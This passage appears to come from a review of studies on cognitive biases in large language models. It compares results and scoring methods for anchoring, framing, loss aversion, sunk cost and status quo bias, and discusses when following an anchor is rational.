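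*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested models that grade text. When the prompt included information about an earlier score, seven of eight models gave lower scores. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores changed the most, by 0.706, but Llama 3.2 3B and GPT-4.1 had the largest standardised effects. Presenting the task as a revision generally had a smaller effect than the full prompt. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the earlier score, because the full prompt added more than a number.

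Jhang's own experiment is the most useful one for current models because it gives the same number two different sources. It has 50 factual questions. The high anchor is 1.5 times the true answer, and the low anchor is the true answer divided by 1.5. One prompt attributes the number to an unrelated random number generator, and another to a "reliable reference source". The index uses logarithms, so that a doubling counts equally for small and large quantities:

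index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

With random anchors, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small average indices. The index was 0.04 for gpt-oss-120B and 0.95 for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Because the high anchor is 2.25 times the low one, these indices mean that Qwen3-8B's estimates were typically about 2.15 times as high after the high anchor as after the low one, and gpt-oss-120B's were only 3% higher. Neither Sonnet 5.5 nor gpt-oss-120B showed significant anchoring in Jhang's preregistered tests.

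| Study | Models | Items | Main condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaki and colleagues | GPT-3 | Strings of 21 lengths | Number in code, or another string | Index of 0.00 to −0.06 |
| *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* | 3 GPT models | 162 comparisons | Number offered as a hint | 11 differences against the hint |
| Malberg and colleagues | 20 | 1,000 tests | No source given | Average score of +0.41 |
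| Kraishan | 7 | 5 | Same templates, newer models | Average score of +0.16 |
| Huang and colleagues | 11 | 100 | Low and high anchors | Index of 0.28 to 0.62, ignoring direction |
| *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* | 5 | 1 product | Launch price | 13.1%, 5.7% and no change in three |
| Bose | gpt-oss-120B | General knowledge | No persona | Index of 0.00 |
| Bose | gpt-oss-120B | Invented quantities | No persona | Index of 0.95 to 1.01 |
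| Jhang | gpt-oss-120B | 50 | Random number | Index of 0.04 |
| Jhang | Qwen3-8B | 50 | Random number | Index of 0.95 |

### Why the anchoring results disagree

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how many of the questions the models could already answer. In Bose's experiment, the anchor had no effect on a model's answers to general-knowledge questions, but the same model's estimates of invented quantities nearly matched the anchor. Jhang dropped the planned significance tests of anchoring for two newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash (at both settings), because they answered so many questions correctly in a trial run.

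Differences in anchoring between models are hard to interpret. Huang and colleagues found less anchoring in larger models and reasoning models. These models may be less susceptible to anchors, or they may just have learned more of the answers. To separate the two explanations, researchers could first ask each question without an anchor, then compare models only on questions where the models are about equally uncertain. Knowledge can't explain why GPT-3 did not follow the anchors, though, since it was uncertain about the lengths.

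An explanation based on the number's relevance fits that result better. A variable in unrelated code is a poor clue to a string's length, whereas hints, opening prices and earlier scores each give some clue to the answer. AnchorBench, a 2026 benchmark by Borjigin and colleagues, separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones. According to Jhang, it does so across several pathways in the prompt. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) puts a sentence about a slot machine before 100 estimation questions. It compares low and high anchors separately with controls matched to each model's tokenizer, which also accounts for the extra length that an anchor usually adds.

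Relevance does not fully explain anchoring either, since Qwen3-8B followed numbers that the prompt described as random. According to Jhang, the stronger GPT models in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* kept following the hints even when told to ignore them or to reason step by step. Everything-PR, a trade publication, similarly reports in *AI Bias Warnings* (2026) that a warning about bias barely changed anchoring in three models.

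The scoring rule affects the size of the effect more than its direction. Malberg and colleagues divide the shift by the larger of the two answers, while Kraishan divides it by the length of the scale. If the larger answer were typically option 6 of 11, Malberg and colleagues' average of 0.41 would be about 0.25 under Kraishan's formula. That would explain more than half of the gap between the two studies, and differences in models, items and settings would explain the rest.

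Averages can also hide unusual answers. In about 3% to 4% of its answers about invented quantities, gpt-oss-120B rejected an implausibly small anchor and gave a number many orders of magnitude larger. These answers would have almost entirely determined a mean, but they hardly affect the median. Bose used the median and reported the frequency of these answers separately.

The answer format also affects the index. Jhang kept the same questions and anchors but asked for five estimates with a weight for each, then took the weighted average. Qwen3-8B's index fell from 0.95 to 0.34 and gpt-oss-120B's rose from 0.04 to 0.20, so the gap between the two models shrank from 0.91 to 0.14.

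### When it is reasonable to use the anchor

Someone who is unsure of an answer and hears a number from a fairly reliable source should move towards it. Bayesian statistics gives the right amount. Suppose a person's own estimate has an error variance of u², and the number they hear is an independent estimate with an error variance of v². If both errors are normally distributed, the best combined estimate is

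(1 − w) × own estimate + w × number, where w = u² / (u² + v²)

If the same source gives a low anchor and a high anchor, the two combined estimates differ by w times the distance between the anchors. The anchoring index therefore equals w, and a perfectly rational person can have any index from 0 to 1.

| Situation | Rational index |
|---|---|
| The person knows the answer | 0 |
| The person and the source are equally reliable | 0.5 |
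| The person knows nothing and the source is informative | Close to 1 |
| The person has some idea and the number is random | 0 |

Both of Bose's results for gpt-oss-120B match a row of this table. The model's index of about 1 on invented quantities is not evidence of bias unless the prompt made clear the number was uninformative. The human index of about 0.49 doesn't prove bias either if participants assumed the experimenter had chosen a sensible number.

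By contrast, Qwen3-8B's index of 0.95 in Jhang's experiment is good evidence of bias. The prompt included a statement that the number came from an unrelated random number generator, so the model should have given it close to zero weight. The main doubt is whether such a small model processed that statement correctly.

Telling the model that a number is random is not enough to test for anchoring if the quantity it must estimate is made up, because no answer is then more accurate than any other, and copying the number doesn't make the estimate worse. Shaki and colleagues avoided this problem by using strings whose length GPT-3 could roughly estimate, which is one reason their null result is still interesting.

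Rational use of an anchor can still cause harm. A company that asks a second model to grade an essay wants an independent opinion. If the second model is given the first score and shifts its own grade towards it, the two grades will agree more than independent grades would.

The anchoring studies differ too much to average. Even a narrower set of similar experiments could share questions, since 30 of Jhang's 50 came from the set Huang and colleagues used.

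### Framing

Studies of framing test at least two effects. In risky-choice framing, such as the disease problem, people choose between a sure option and a gamble. In attribute framing, they judge one thing described in either positive or negative terms, such as by its success rate or its failure rate.

| Study | Models | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malberg and colleagues | 20 | Positive and negative descriptions | Average score of about +0.41 |
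| Kraishan | 7 | Five of the same items | −0.34, with a doubtful sign |
| Liu and colleagues | 10 | Disease problem | Most models chose the sure option in both versions |
| Bose | gpt-oss-120B | Disease problem | 0.02 unnamed, 0.62 named |
| Pilli and Nallur | GPT-4.1 | Three problems, answered as a participant | Cohen's h of 0.65 to 2.22 |
| Jhang | 4 | Success and failure rates | Gap of 9.2 points |

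Jhang's attribute-framing problems have a correct answer. For example, suppose 60% of people are in group A, where 55% succeed, and 40% are in group B, where 25% succeed. The overall success rate is 0.6 × 55 + 0.4 × 25, or 43%. A second version of the problem gives the failure rates instead, 45% and 75%, but still asks for the chance of success. Four models that answered without extended reasoning gave answers to the two versions that differed by 9.2 points on average. When they were prompted to work through the arithmetic, the gap fell to zero.

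The gap looks more like a calculation error than a preference for positive wording. In an earlier round with three such problems, the correct answers were 43%, 46% and 57%. A model that combined the failure rates correctly but didn't convert the result to a success rate would answer 57%, 54% and 43%, an average gap of 12 points. When models answered on unusual scales such as 0 to 13, the observed gap was 13.1 points for GPT-4o-mini and 11.2 for Qwen3-8B. This mistake alone can't explain the 21.9-point gap for Nemotron 3.5, a larger open model. The reasoning model gpt-oss-120B had no gap.

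*CogBias* instead reports how often a model's answer to the framing treatment matched its control answer. Averaged over its three models, only 17.7% of answers matched, and a debiasing instruction raised this to 24.3%. A one-point change counts as a mismatch just as a change across the whole scale does, so Huang and colleagues' figures show that answers often changed, but not how far or in which direction. Everything-PR found a framing gap of 54 points in its three-model study, and a warning barely changed it. That gap is as large as the one Tversky and Kahneman found with the disease problem, and it shows that near-zero results in other studies don't apply to every model and prompt.

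Risky-choice and attribute framing should not go into the same average. For risky-choice framing, researchers could compare how often a model picks the sure option in the gain and loss versions, then pool the differences. They would need to separate ordinary prompts from those that name the experiment or ask the model to play a participant. Several studies use the disease problem itself, so for now the average would mostly reflect responses to that one famous problem.

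### Loss aversion

The coin tosses that Yechiam and Tarabeih offered to models paid $6 for a win. If a loss costs L dollars, the simplest model of loss aversion says that a person is indifferent when

6 = λ × L

where λ is the weight on losses. Someone with λ = 2 rejects any toss that could lose more than $3. The weight of 1.09 that Yechiam and Tarabeih found for GPT-4o without a research abstract means rejecting losses above about $5.50, which is very weak loss aversion.

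Kraishan's average score for loss aversion across seven newer models was −0.59. Despite the opposite sign, this could reflect almost the same behaviour as GPT-4o's 1.09, because the two studies have different neutral points. A model that always takes the option with the higher average payoff has a λ of exactly 1 on the coin tosses but, as Kraishan notes, a negative score on the benchmark's items.

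Other studies test loss aversion only as part of a broader measure. Knipper and colleagues found that 37% to 46% of answers were biased in the direction prospect theory predicts. Prospect theory is Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choice, which includes loss aversion. Bini and colleagues' result for preferences combines six different questions, so it is weak evidence about loss aversion in particular.

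These results can't be averaged, even after rescaling, because a score of zero does not mean the same thing in each study. If researchers published every accept-or-reject decision along with the possible gains and losses, a meta-analyst could estimate λ for each model directly.

### Sunk cost

Two studies that directly tested the effect of past spending found little or none. Pagliaro found a weak or negligible effect in eight models. Bose found no effect in gpt-oss-120B, but its prompts almost revealed the better choice. Pagliaro's result is more informative because it covers more models and wordings.

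Kraishan's slightly negative score of −0.07 is for escalation of commitment, so it does not belong in this comparison.

A model with no sunk cost effect would differ clearly from people on the airline question. The human effect is small on Klein and colleagues' football ticket question, so only a precise test would show a difference there.

Pagliaro's and Bose's results are similar enough to average in principle, since both compare decisions with and without past spending. But an average close to zero would not help much in predicting how a model responds to a manager who describes a half-finished project with uncertain prospects. A meta-analyst should at least separate prompts like Bose's from prompts that leave the decision open.

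### Status quo bias

The studies differ on the direction of status quo bias. In the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, the models' answers favored change on average, but Jhang reports that Horton and colleagues found a preference for the status quo in their simulated economic experiments.

The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) reports that language models strongly favored existing policies. Researchers there wrote more than 7,500 questions about car purchases, recipes, home heating and climate policy, and put each one to at least six of 11 models, for a total of nearly 55,000 prompts. When asked whether to proceed with a plan, the models answered yes 70% of the time if it was already in place and 34% if it was new.

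A gap of 36 percentage points is large enough to matter to anyone who uses a chatbot for policy advice. It is weaker evidence of a bias, because whether a plan is already in place is relevant to the decision. Somebody has already approved the plan and paid to set it up, and stopping it may break promises or contracts. A careful human adviser might also be slower to recommend a new plan than to continue an existing one.

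The car results are even harder to interpret. The models recommended electric vehicles more often to users who said they were in Norway than to users in Canada, but less often than people in either country were buying them. Market share is a poor standard for advice. Suppose 30% of new cars are electric, and a model gets the same description of a typical driver 100 times. If it always recommends the car that suits that driver best, it will recommend an electric one either every time or never, and neither result would show a bias for or against change.

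Jhang gave models 32 everyday decisions between two options and told them that one option had been made the status quo or the default at random, and that switching was free. This removed most of the information from the label. The models then gave the probability that a particular option was better for the person. None of the planned tests confirmed an effect of either label. Advice from someone who had reviewed the person's circumstances moved the answer by more than five points in every configuration, so the models could respond to a reason for preferring an option.

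The contrast suggests that models in the Waterloo study may have been responding to what "already in place" implies. It doesn't prove it, because the two studies also used different models and questions, and Jhang measured judgments about another person while the Waterloo team measured recommendations. Jhang also cautions that failing to confirm an effect does not show that the effect is absent. A direct test would rerun the Waterloo policy questions with a statement that the plan's status is random and that starting or stopping it costs nothing.

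Prompts that ask a model to imitate people produce a third kind of result. In *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026), people who made decisions through a chatbot preferred options labelled as the status quo, and GPT models told to act like humans reproduced this preference accurately. When told to act with biases, the models exaggerated the preference and showed it in cases where people did not. Pilli and Nallur's results for GPT-4.1 were similar. These experiments measure how well a model simulates people, not whether its own advice favours the status quo.

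An average of all these studies would mix informative labels, random labels and role-play, so its sign would depend mainly on how many studies of each kind it included. A reviewer could pool the Waterloo policy questions with other tests of advice about real plans, and Jhang's with other tests of random labels, but each group so far has only one clear member.
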